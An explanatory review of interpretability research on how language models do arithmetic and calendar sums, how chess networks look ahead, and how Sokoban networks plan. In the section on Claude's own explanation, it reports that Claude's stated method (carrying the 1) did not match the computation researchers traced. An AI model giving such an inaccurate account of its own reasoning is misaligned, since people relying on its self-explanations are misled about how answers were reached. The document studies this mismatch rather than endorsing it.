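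Multiplication errors seem to follow a different pattern. Bolton and colleagues found that the noise formula fitted Qwen3.5-2B's errors on products of two-digit numbers worse than a constant error rate did. The carry potential varies much more in multiplication, reaching 17 for 99 × 99, but always stays below 3 when adding three numbers. Carry-like errors did appear at the front of the longest products, where 64% of wrong digits in the ten-thousands column and 85% in the hundred-thousands column were off by one.

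### Other formats, longer sums and larger models

The studies of addition mostly used bare sums. Naganna and colleagues tested whether Llama 3 models use the same neurons for sums written in symbols, as Python code and as word problems. They identified the most important neurons for each format, then selected the ones shared by all three. Keeping only these neurons in the later MLP layers preserved most of the models' performance, and removing them damaged it in every format.

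The researchers then took problems that a model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This fixed more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions, while copying the activations of randomly chosen neurons fixed almost none. Naganna and colleagues conclude that a model fails because the shared neurons have the wrong activations, not because it uses different neurons. However, the copied activations came from a run with the same two numbers, so they carried information about the right answer.

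The rules assigned to these neurons varied more across formats than the set of neurons did. Averaged across the four operations, only 30.6% of the shared neurons had exactly the same types of rule in all three formats, though most of the labels overlapped.

Sums with more digits than those in training are a harder test of whether a model has learned a general procedure. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports that training can improve a model's periodic representation of numbers while its accuracy on these longer sums still collapses. The study's probes could not fully determine whether the model lacks a procedure that extends to longer numbers or fails to represent those numbers properly.

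All these models are small and old by the standards of late 2026. GPT-J came out in 2021 and has 6 billion weights. The largest model in these experiments, Llama 3 70B, came out in 2024. Kantamneni and Tegmark warn that models of different sizes may learn different algorithms. Even within the Llama 3 family, swapping digit groups worked less than half as often in the 70B model as in the 8B one.

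## How does Claude add 36 and 59, and how does Llama add months?

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, computed a single sum, 36 + 59. The model estimates the rough size of the answer, works out the last digit separately, and combines the two. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) mentions that the model might instead have memorised huge tables of sums, or added in columns and carried, as children learn to do in school. Neither explanation fitted Claude, and Nikankin and colleagues had already rejected both for smaller models.

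### How researchers trace an answer

Individual neurons in a large model often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a substitute for the model's MLP layers. They built it from artificial neurons called features and trained it to reproduce the layers' outputs with as few active features as possible. The version for Claude has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 6.

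An attribution graph shows which active features influence each other and the output on one particular prompt. The strength of each link is

link = activation of the earlier feature × weight between the two features

The researchers remove the weak links and group features that play similar roles, which leaves a diagram small enough to read.

The graph describes the substitute, which may work differently from the model. The substitute includes error terms that nobody can interpret for whatever the features fail to reproduce, and it copies the model's attention patterns without explaining them. The researchers therefore treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing the features' activations in the model itself. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts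 they tried.

### Two paths to 95

The prompt was "calc: 36+59=". To find out what each feature responds to, the researchers also ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The table shows the two main paths in the graph.

| Step | Rough size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Read the numbers | One is near 36, the other near 60 | One ends in 6, the other in 9 |
| Combine them | "Near 36 plus near 60" | "Ends in 6 plus ends in 9" |
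| Describe the sum | Near 92 | Ends in 5 |

The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the estimate only has to be roughly right. Ameisen and colleagues also describe a third path of medium precision that helps narrow down the sum's size.

The features in the middle row work like entries in a lookup table. The network needs them because a feature adds up its inputs and is active only if the total is above a threshold. Suppose a single feature responded to every pair of digits that adds up to 5, including 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Each digit contributes a fixed amount to the total. Together, the pairs 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four contributions, so at least one of them must also exceed the threshold, even though neither adds up to 5. The network therefore has to recognise narrower combinations first and then combine several of them to detect "ends in 5".

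To test the graph, the researchers reversed the activations of one group of features at a time. Reversing the features for a final 6 shut down the last-digit path but left the estimate near 92 mostly intact. The model answered 98, as one would expect if it had added 9 to itself in the units column. But reversing the features for a final 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, so Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact digits. Reversing the rough-size features suppressed the estimate and left the last-digit path intact.

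Nikankin and colleagues described addition in language models as a bag of heuristics. Ameisen and colleagues found many of the same rules in Claude, but call the collection a "Graph of Heuristics" because simple rules about the inputs feed into more precise rules about the sum. They also note that Claude's two paths resemble the long and short waves in Kantamneni and Tegmark's account. Some of Claude's features, such as those for sums that start with a particular digit, don't fit that account.

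### Claude's own explanation

The researchers asked Claude what 36 + 59 is and then how it got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens. But when they computed a graph for the 95 in this conversation, they found the same features as before.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch between Claude's explanation and its calculation to training. A language model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, which usually describe the method taught in school. It learns to do arithmetic because training adjusts its weights toward correct answers, whatever steps produce them.

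Claude's explanation was partly right, since the model does combine 6 and 9 as a memorised fact. It differs from the graph on the tens digit, which depends on a carry from the units in the school method but comes from a separate estimate of size in the graph. The best evidence for the graph is that this estimate remained when the researchers suppressed the last-digit path.

The changed answers are weaker evidence against carrying, because 6 + 9, 9 + 9 and 6 + 6 all carry a 1. A better test would replace the "6 plus 9" feature with one for "1 plus 4", whose sum also ends in 5 but carries nothing. A model that carried would answer 85, while a model with two separate paths would still answer 95.

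*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes a direct search for a carry in another language model. Its researchers swapped activations between sums with and without a carry, and at first seemed to have found where the model stores the carry. But in the pairs of sums they used, the carry always coincided with a particular change in the tens digit. When they chose the pairs at random, the test failed completely, so they had probably found where the model stores the tens digit of the answer.

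### The same feature in journals and tables

The "6 plus 9" feature is also active in text that does not look like arithmetic. It was active in a table of astronomical measurements where each period lasted 38 or 39 minutes and one began at minute 6, so the next number should be 45. It was also active in a table of costs where $26,880 was due to rise by $8,970 and the next entry began with 35.

Lindsey and colleagues studied one such case more closely, a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal published its first volume in 1960, so a volume's year is 1959 plus its number, and volume 36 appeared in 1995. The graph for this date contained five of the features from plain sums. These combined with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0.

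The researchers then replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with the one for "9 plus 9", and the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, so the model uses the feature to predict the date. The researchers did not report the same test for the astronomical or cost tables, where the evidence is only that the feature was active in the right place.

Sums can also be intermediate steps. For "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 pushed the model toward answering 9. Other features, which respond to the type of expression, helped it multiply the 9 by 3 instead and correctly answer 27.

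Even features this simple are easy to mislabel. Ameisen and colleagues first mistook the "6 plus 9" feature for a general "sum ends in 5" feature, based on examples of ordinary text, and they discovered the mistake only because they could test every pair of numbers. The substitute may also split the calculation into smaller pieces than the model does. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) uses the lookup-table features as its example of a very fine decomposition.

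*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a test of circuit tracing on GPT-2 small, which had to complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a plausible later year. Earlier work had found neurons that favour years after the starting year and suppress years before it. Circuit tracing found features that favour large numbers, but the feature with the most influence on one of the likely answers favoured them regardless of the starting year, so it could favour 62 even for a war that began in 1790. Attribution graphs can therefore show relevant parts of a mechanism but describe them differently from an analysis of the neurons.

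### The circles for days and months

Adding months differs from ordinary addition because the count starts again after December, so six months after August is February. Small networks trained on modular addition handle this by placing numbers on a circle. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B also arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles, in calendar order.

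To test whether models use the circles, they asked the models questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Llama 3 8B answered 143 of 144 questions about months correctly, but only 29 of 49 about weekdays. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it got almost all the questions of both kinds wrong.

The researchers then edited the circles in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. At the position of the word "Monday", for example, they moved the activations to the circle's point for another day and set everything outside the circle to its average. In early layers, this edit changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's entire activations at that position. Engels and colleagues concluded that the models use these circles to do modular addition.

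The experiment shows that the models read the starting day from the circle, but not that they add by moving around it. A model that converted each day into a number and then added normally would react to the edit the same way.

Engels and colleagues also reported that "very late on Monday" lies slightly closer to Tuesday than "very early on Monday", as if the circle represented time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times moved a day's representation by at most 6.3° around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as much. Pushing the activations around the circle had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted for an event. The circle seems to hold seven separate states, with no meaningful positions between them.

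### Llama adds first and finds the month afterwards

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, looked at how Llama-3.1-8B gets from the question to the answer. They asked it about months, weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock, and compared these questions with plain sums. The circles suggested that the model would add in steps of 12, 7 or 24. Instead, it answers "What month is six months after August?" like this:

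1. It treats August as 8.
2. It adds 6 and 8 to get 14.
3. It converts 14 into February.

To find where the addition happens, the researchers searched for small sets of directions in the residual stream that each carry one quantity. They tested each set by swapping its contents between questions. For example, moving the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce December. At the last position in the prompt, swaps of both the starting point and the number of steps worked more than 93% of the time just before the MLP in layer 18. Just after that MLP, these swaps worked much less well, but the researchers could swap the result instead. The MLP in layer 18 therefore does a large part of the addition.

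If the model added by moving around the calendar circle, the circle should be present where the addition happens. The researchers found the circle in most layers at the position of the month's name, but at the last position it did not appear reliably until layers 22 to 25, after the addition.

In their strongest test, the researchers copied results between calendar questions and plain sums. When they copied the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Copying produced the predicted answer at least 40% of the time across all three calendar tasks, and for months it worked about as often as the model normally answers correctly.

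In the other direction, they copied the result of "six months after August" into a plain sum, and the model tended to answer 14. More than 60% of the swaps from months gave the expected number or that number plus 100, such as 114. The extra 100 may appear because questions about months never require the model to track hundreds. None of the swaps made it answer with a month. It also gave different numbers for 3 and 15, although both stand for March, and a calculation that used only a 12-step circle would have lost that difference.

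The model's mistakes also suggest that it computes an ordinary sum first and then converts it to a month, rather than turning around a circle. With offsets of up to two years, it answered every month question correctly when the answer fell within the same calendar year, but only 55% of those that went past December. Turning around a circle should be equally easy in both cases. Larger offsets explain part of the gap, but even when the offset was at most one cycle, most errors were on questions that passed the end of the cycle. In many of the wrong answers about months, the model had added correctly. When the researchers copied the intermediate results from these questions into plain sums, 63% of the swaps produced the correct total, such as 30 for twenty months after October.

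### The 28 neurons

Next, Feucht and colleagues looked for the neurons in layer 18 that write the sum. They scored each neuron from 0 to 1 by how closely its output aligns with the directions they had found for the results of plain sums. Only 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, scored above their cutoff of 0.4. All the neurons they identified in the same way for months and weekdays were among these 28.

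The table shows the model's accuracy when the researchers switched off either these neurons or all the others in the layer's MLP. The calendar questions use offsets of up to one cycle.

| Task | Unchanged | Only the 28 neurons on | The 28 neurons off | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |
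| Plain sums | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |

These neurons account for most of their layer's contribution to the sum, but the other layers stayed active in every test. Accuracy without these neurons also remained well above chance, so other parts of the model must contribute to the sum.

The neurons fall into groups that respond periodically to the sum, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, the same base-10 periods that earlier studies had found in number representations. Each group adds a vector that points to the answer's position on its own circle. When the question is what time it is four hours after 18:00, the groups with periods 5, 10 and 20 all point to a remainder of 2, and the group with period 2 points to an even number. These fit the correct answer, 22, but also 2 and 42. The groups with periods 50 and 100 were almost inactive on this question, so the answer's rough size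 must come from somewhere else. The researchers suspect that they missed some neurons with long periods, because when they left only the 28 neurons active, the errors were mainly in sums of large numbers.

Kantamneni and Tegmark could not show how a model turns two numbers into a wave in their sum. Llama's neurons suggest part of the answer. Each neuron multiplies two signals, and on questions about hours, the two signals mainly follow different inputs in 17 of the 28 neurons. In one neuron, for example, the first signal responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the second responds when the offset leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 5. The Clock algorithm also multiplies a wave in one number by a wave in the other, but the resemblance is loose because one of Llama's signals first passes through a nonlinear function. In plain sums, both signals mix the two inputs in all 28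 neurons, so how Llama combines them is clearer for hours than for ordinary addition.

The researchers also trained probes for the waves on plain sums alone, then used them to set the sum directly in calendar questions. Changing the total for "four months after March" from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. This worked on average, but they had to make the waves ten times as strong as normal, and it mostly failed on some questions, such as "three months after January".

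Weekdays fit the account least well. Swaps between weekdays and plain sums worked best when Monday counted as 5, but probe experiments worked best when Saturday counted as 0, which would make Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues suggest that weekdays have no standard numbering, but they do not claim to understand how the model numbers them.

### Reusing one way to add

Claude and Llama both reuse the mechanism they use for plain sums in problems that are not written as sums. To date a journal volume, Claude has to supply the year before the journal's first volume, and to answer a calendar question, Llama has to turn August into 8. Once a model can produce the numbers to add, it doesn't need to learn addition again for each subject. One disadvantage is that Llama has to convert the total back into a month, which it often fails to do when the total is large.

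The evidence for reuse is broader for Llama than for Claude. Feucht and colleagues tested hundreds of calendar questions, swapped results in both directions, and switched off the same neurons in every task. For Claude, the causal evidence outside ordinary arithmetic comes mainly from the change to a single citation.

The two mechanisms look different, but part of the difference may come from the methods used to study them. Claude has a separate feature for "6 plus 9", while Llama's waves with period 10 give the same last digit without a separate entry for each pair. Claude's features belong to a substitute model trained to keep as few features active as possible, which favours narrow features, whereas Llama's neurons are parts of the model itself. Researchers would have to apply both methods to the same model to find out whether the lookup table and the waves are two descriptions of one calculation.

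Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only questions that count forward, so we don't know whether the same neurons help find the month four months before July. They also did not work out how the later layers turn 14 into February. The model can't be relying on a general skill at modular arithmetic, because it does worse when asked explicitly for a sum modulo 7, 12 or 24 than when asked about days, months or hours.

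## Does a chess network look ahead without a search program?

A chess network that could have relied on rules of thumb instead represents moves several turns ahead and uses them to choose its next move. This contrasts with arithmetic in language models, where researchers expected one procedure and found many small rules.

Chess engines based on neural networks usually combine the network with a separate search program. In Leela Chess Zero, the strongest engine of this kind, the network takes a single position, gives each legal move a probability, and estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. The search program plays out lines of moves, runs the network on each new position, and spends more time on moves that the network gives a high probability or that lead to good positions. The engine then plays the move that the search visited most often.

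Leela's network plays well even without its search program. A bot that used only the network's move probabilities reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far better than most amateurs. When a search program looks ahead for it, the network would seem to need only pattern recognition. For example, a knight fork, in which a knight attacks two valuable pieces at once, often wins material, so a network could learn to favour forks from their shape alone.

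In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested whether heuristics explain this strength. They treated the question as open, so they recorded a weaker expectation than researchers did for Othello-GPT. But they cited earlier evidence that networks with a residual stream mostly add up many shallow computations, which pointed toward heuristics. They tested for look-ahead, in which a network represents future moves and uses them to choose the current one. Search would also require the network to compare alternative lines of play.

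### Puzzles that defeat simple heuristics

The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights. Each of the 64 squares has its own residual stream, and the logit for a move depends only on the final vectors of the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store future moves in the residual streams of the squares those moves involve.

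Heuristics are enough in many positions, so the researchers looked for positions where they fail. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best line for both sides. They discarded a puzzle if a much smaller network gave any of the player's moves in that line a probability above 10%, and kept it only if Leela gave each of those moves at least 50%. The small network also had to give the opponent's reply a fairly high probability. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

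In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, and Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn. White's rook then moves from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate. A player who hasn't seen the rook move, which is the third move counting both sides' turns, would think the knight move just loses a piece.

### Three tests for look-ahead

The first test was activation patching. The researchers made an altered version of each position by adding or removing a pawn, or by moving another piece. The change had to ruin Leela's best move but barely change the small network's output, so that it would matter for reasons that simple heuristics miss. They then patched activations from the altered version into the original, one square and one layer at a time.

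In the example, patching the altered square, h6, had the largest effect in the early layers. In the middle layers, the largest effect came from patching h4, where the rook gives checkmate, and in the late layers from patching g6, where the knight lands. The information that mattered had therefore moved from h6 to h4 and then to g6.

The same pattern held across the whole set. In layer 10, patching the landing square of the third move lowered the log odds of the right move, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by an average of 1.88, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 13%. As a control, the researchers took the largest effect among the 61 squares other than the altered square and the landing squares of the first and third moves. This averaged 0.55, enough to lower the probability from 50% to 37%.

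Jenner and colleagues next looked for the attention heads that carry this information. One head, L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12), had a much larger effect than any other. It often copies information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first (from h4 to g6 in the example), which they describe as moving it "backward in time". Setting the single attention weight between these two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

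Other heads each follow the moves of one type of piece. The researchers found 22 heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks among the network's 360. If the network uses them to work out what a piece could do after the third move, blocking the information they carry from the square where the piece lands should make the right move less likely. In puzzles whose lines continued past the third move, blocking this information in the heads for that type of piece lowered the log odds of the right move by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Blocking it in heads for other pieces, or blocking information from a random square, had little effect. This is strong evidence for look-ahead because the piece has not yet reached the square.

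In the third test, a probe tried to read the future move directly. It gave each square *y* the score

*score(y)* = *h*ᵧᵀ *U*ᵀ*V* *h*₁ + *c*

where *h*₁ is the vector at the landing square of the first move and *h*ᵧ is the vector at square *y*. The probe learns the tables *U* and *V* and the constant *c*. The formula resembles the way an attention head matches queries with keys. After layer 12, the probe found the landing square of the third move 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a copy of Leela with random weights.

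Jenner and colleagues did not calculate a baseline like the one Garg calculated for Othello, so it is unclear how often one could guess the third move from simpler facts about the position, such as which pieces are close to the king. Their case for look-ahead depends more on the interventions.

They also did not work out the exact algorithm or test whether the network compares different lines. In 83% of their puzzles, the opponent captures on the square where the first piece landed, usually because the player has sacrificed it. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles, and there the single weight in L12H12 mattered less than the head's other weights combined. The evidence is therefore strongest for sacrifices in difficult positions, and there is little evidence about ordinary moves.

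### Longer lines and alternative moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves of a line, which are the player's own third and fourth. Patching the landing square of the fifth move had a clear effect in some types of puzzle and almost none in others. For the seventh move, patching had only a small effect, and probes could decode the move only slightly better from the trained network than from a random one. The seventh move therefore seems to be close to the limit of the network's look-ahead.

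L12H12 also carried information back from these later moves. It mattered most in lines that ended in checkmate, while L12H17, another head in the same layer, mattered more in lines that did not. The same patterns of captures affected L12H12 similarly whether they came early or late in a line, which suggests the network reuses part of its mechanism for later moves.

Cruz also looked for evidence that the network considers more than one line. Only 609 of about four million puzzles met the conditions, which included two first moves that Leela rated at 30% or more and a clear continuation after each. Patching the landing square of the third move in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely.

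Leela therefore represents parts of both lines, but this does not show that it compares them. The probabilities of all moves must add up to 1, so anything that weakens one candidate strengthens the rest. L12H12 also seemed to carry information within each line. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found a similar separation in BT4, a newer and stronger Leela network. They trained a substitute made of features, like the one used to study Claude's addition, but theirs covered the attention layers as well as the MLP layers. For each of the two most likely moves in a position, they listed the 100 features that most influenced its probability. On average, only 7% of the features on either list appeared on both, compared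 with 0.17% for random lists.

Lin and colleagues call this parallel reasoning. When BT4 strongly preferred one move, removing a feature changed later features for the same move by an average of 67%, but features for the other move by only 2%. A search program uses its results from one line to set how much time it spends on another. The network's design may encourage the separation, since each move's logit comes from its own pair of squares.

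If a network worked through a sequence of moves one at a time, longer sequences might depend more on its deeper layers. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) reports a related test on Maia-3, a network that imitates human players at a chosen skill level. Raising the skill setting shifted the influence on a move toward deeper attention layers. The shift was larger for moves leading to checkmate than for other moves in the same positions, but the difference was similar for checkmates in one, two and three moves (0.15, 0.10 and 0.12 layers). This is only weak evidence against working one move at a time, because the test measured the effect of skill and used a different network.

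### Solutions that disappear before the output

BT4 can find long checkmates without any search program. It solved 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles and 70.7% of mate-in-five puzzles. Yet in one position Lin and colleagues studied, it gave a pawn capture a higher probability (35.8%) than an immediate checkmate by the queen (28.8%). When they removed White's own pawn on g2, which plays no part in the checkmate, the queen move rose to 91.7%. Switching off a feature that detects the pawn had almost the same effect. They concluded that the network had given too much weight to defence.

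Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found many such cases in the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied. They converted the activations after each layer into move probabilities. In many puzzles, which they call forgotten puzzles, the correct move ranked first in a middle layer but not in the final output. They collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles by applying Jenner's filters but requiring the final answer to be wrong, compared with 23,601 solved puzzles.

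The middle layers might have found these moves by luck, because they favour aggressive moves and 87% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice. To check, the researchers repeated Jenner's three tests and found largely the same patterns. Removing the single weight in L12H12 again lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, and a probe found the third move up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. The network was therefore looking ahead in many of these positions, although some of the early solutions could still have been lucky.

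The researchers then measured what kinds of moves each layer favours. For a property *c*, such as the safety of the player's king, they calculated the average change that a layer's move probabilities would produce:

Δ*c* = Σ *p(m)* × (*c* after move *m* − *c* before it)

Sandmann and colleagues took the measures of king safety and threats from Stockfish 8, an older version of another chess engine. The late layers put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. They concluded that a learned preference for safe play overrides the result of look-ahead.

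To test this, the researchers shifted the activations after layer 13, the second-to-last layer, in a direction that reduces the weight the network gives to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, its solve rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, while shifts in random directions helped far less.

With the push, the network also solved about a third of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before, but it failed 129 puzzles it had previously solved. The push therefore seems to make its play bolder in general, as well as undoing the override. The experiment supports the view that caution causes many of the errors, but Sandmann and colleagues did not find the steps by which the network overrides the solution.

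Leela's network learns to match how often the search program visits each move, so the researchers ran that search on the forgotten puzzles to check whether training had rewarded the wrong moves. The search gave the right move an average of 93.1% of its visits, so training would have favoured the solution if these positions had come up. The network therefore probably learned its caution from more ordinary games and applied it where it does not fit.

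That caution helps in ordinary play. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) trained BT4 further through self-play without a search program. Its accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and its playing strength held steady or improved slightly. Training on puzzles alone produced the largest gains in puzzle solving but lowered its playing strength by about 260 rating points. In 71% of the puzzles the original network failed, the right move was its second choice, which is consistent with the idea that it often comes close to the solution and then ranks another move higher.

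Miłosz and colleagues also warn against calling such networks "grandmaster-level". The label is based mostly on fast online games and matches between engines, and ratings from the two can differ widely. One searchless network was rated 2895 against people on Lichess but 2299 in an engine tournament.

### Planning in networks that play Sokoban

Researchers have a much more detailed account of planning in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes onto marked targets on a grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. The networks learn by trial and error and have no built-in model of what each move will do. Unlike Leela's network, they are recurrent, which means they run the same layers several times before each move and keep their activations from one move to the next.

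In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say that a network plans only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. Using linear probes, the researchers could read from the network whether a box would later leave a given square, and in which direction. They could read the player's route in a similar way. The planned routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and sometimes changed when the first route was blocked. When the researchers made the network wait five steps before moving, its plans became more accurate.

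The researchers then edited the network's plans in levels with both a short route and a long one. They added the probe's "never" direction along the short route and pointed the first step toward the long one. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route.

| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
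| Player's route, random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

These edits show that the network acts on its plans, but the evidence that it evaluates them came mostly from individual examples. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) had also reported strong evidence for plans in a similar network. It reported "very limited evidence" for search because it found no mechanism for choosing between plans.

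Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, later found such a mechanism in the same network. Some of its activations form grids that match the board, and each of these grids stands for one direction. A high value at a square means that a box there will be pushed in that direction. The network builds a plan in four steps:

1. It marks the first few squares of possible paths next to the boxes and targets.
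2. Its weights extend each path square by square, turning when the way ahead is blocked.
3. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it.
4. If two paths leave the same box in different directions, the stronger one suppresses the other.

To test the last step, the researchers took a level with two equally good paths and removed the weights that connect two directions. Both paths then stayed active. Between moves, they also erased the 59 grids that store the network's planned paths, which cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 grids cut it by only 10.5%. Part of that gap comes from the larger number of path grids, but erasing a random 37 of them still cut the share by 41.3%. Four other networks trained from different starting weights showed the same main parts.

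This is closer to search than anything researchers have shown in Leela, because the network extends several paths, drops bad ones and chooses among the rest. The network usually chooses a short path because short paths connect a box to its target first, not because it calculates and compares their lengths. When the researchers made a longer path connect first, the network took it.

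## Do chess networks hold concepts that grandmasters lack?

AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess engine, learned by playing against itself, without using any human games. It combines a network with a search program, as does Leela, which began as an open-source version of it. Nobody gave the network ideas such as king safety, so it could have developed ways of judging positions that human players don't have. Researchers first looked for human concepts in the network and found many. They then searched for concepts that people lack and tried to teach some to four grandmasters.

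### Probing for human concepts

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) defines a concept as a function that turns a position into a number. A simple one gives 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Others score how freely the pieces can move or how safe the king is. The researchers took many concepts from the formula that Stockfish 8, an older engine, uses to evaluate positions, and wrote 116 more.

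The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each concept, at each of the network's 20 layers and at many points in its training. They trained the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games. For comparison, they also probed the raw input and a network with random weights. If a concept is easier to read from the trained network than from either of these, the trained network's own calculations must have made it easier to read.

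Probes could read many concepts from the network after about 32,000 of the million training steps. An earlier version of the paper, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), reports that a probe could explain more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score from layer 10 onward. Probes could also tell whether the opponent was threatening checkmate in one move, which takes a little look-ahead. A few concepts stayed hard to read, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop.

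The researchers also tried to predict the network's evaluation of a position with a formula based on the difference between the two sides' pieces. After 128,000 training steps, its weights were close to the piece values that beginners learn. King safety and mobility became important later in training than the number of pieces did.

These results went against a common belief, described in the 2021 version, that networks learn representations with little resemblance to human understanding. But the probes show only correlations, so a probe for king safety might be detecting a feature that usually accompanies king safety.

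### What a list of human concepts leaves out

Training a probe requires positions labeled for whether a concept is present, so probes can only test for concepts that people can already recognize. Even if probes recovered every concept on McGrath's list perfectly, the network could still contain others.

Two findings suggested that the list of concepts was incomplete. For most concepts, the probes' accuracy levelled off or fell about halfway through the network, and McGrath and colleagues concluded that their list mainly covered the earlier layers. They also split the network's activations into recurring patterns without using labels, and could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers. Some of these could be new chess ideas, but others may be steps in choosing a move.

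*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar decline in a transformer with 270 million weights that plays without search. Probes for six human concepts, such as control of the centre, were often 80–85% accurate in the early layers but typically 50–65% accurate by layer 15 of 18. This decline shows only that the probes could no longer detect the human concepts, although the paper describes the later representations as "alien". McGrath's team had suggested that, when accuracy drops like this, the network may have used the information and discarded it, or encoded it in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

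Lomasov and colleagues also tested the probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares. The accuracy of their best method fell by 4 to 11 percentage points. They take this as evidence that the network relies on memorised patterns. But they trained the probes only on standard chess, so the drop may reflect the probes' poor fit to unfamiliar positions.

A mismatch with a human concept can also have a mundane cause. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where their probe for Stockfish's score made its largest errors. In all 12 of those where the probe rated White too highly, White could capture Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish's formula does not need to account for such exchanges because its search plays them out. AlphaZero's search may stop partway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the rest.

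### Extracting a concept without a label

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, replaced the human labels with AlphaZero's preferences. They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher, enough to score about 61% against the other, so these differences were likely to involve ideas the network had learned late in training.

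For each position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and several worse ones. Let *z*⁺ₜ be the network's activations after *t* moves of the preferred line, and *z*⁻ₜ the activations at the same point in a worse line. The researchers looked for a direction *v* that makes

‖*v*‖₁ as small as possible, such that *v · z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v · z*⁻ₜ at every step *t*

The product *v · z* measures how strongly the concept is present, so it must be at least as high throughout the preferred line as in the worse one. ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of *v*'s entries, and keeping it small sets most of them to zero. A vector of zeros would also satisfy the condition, so the search has to exclude it. The search is a convex optimisation problem, so standard programs can reliably find the best solution.

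To rule out directions that fit by accident, the researchers added more lines of inferior play that branch off later. For plans that work by preventing something, they reversed the inequality. Many of the resulting directions still represented familiar concepts or applied to only one position.

### Filtering for what is teachable and new

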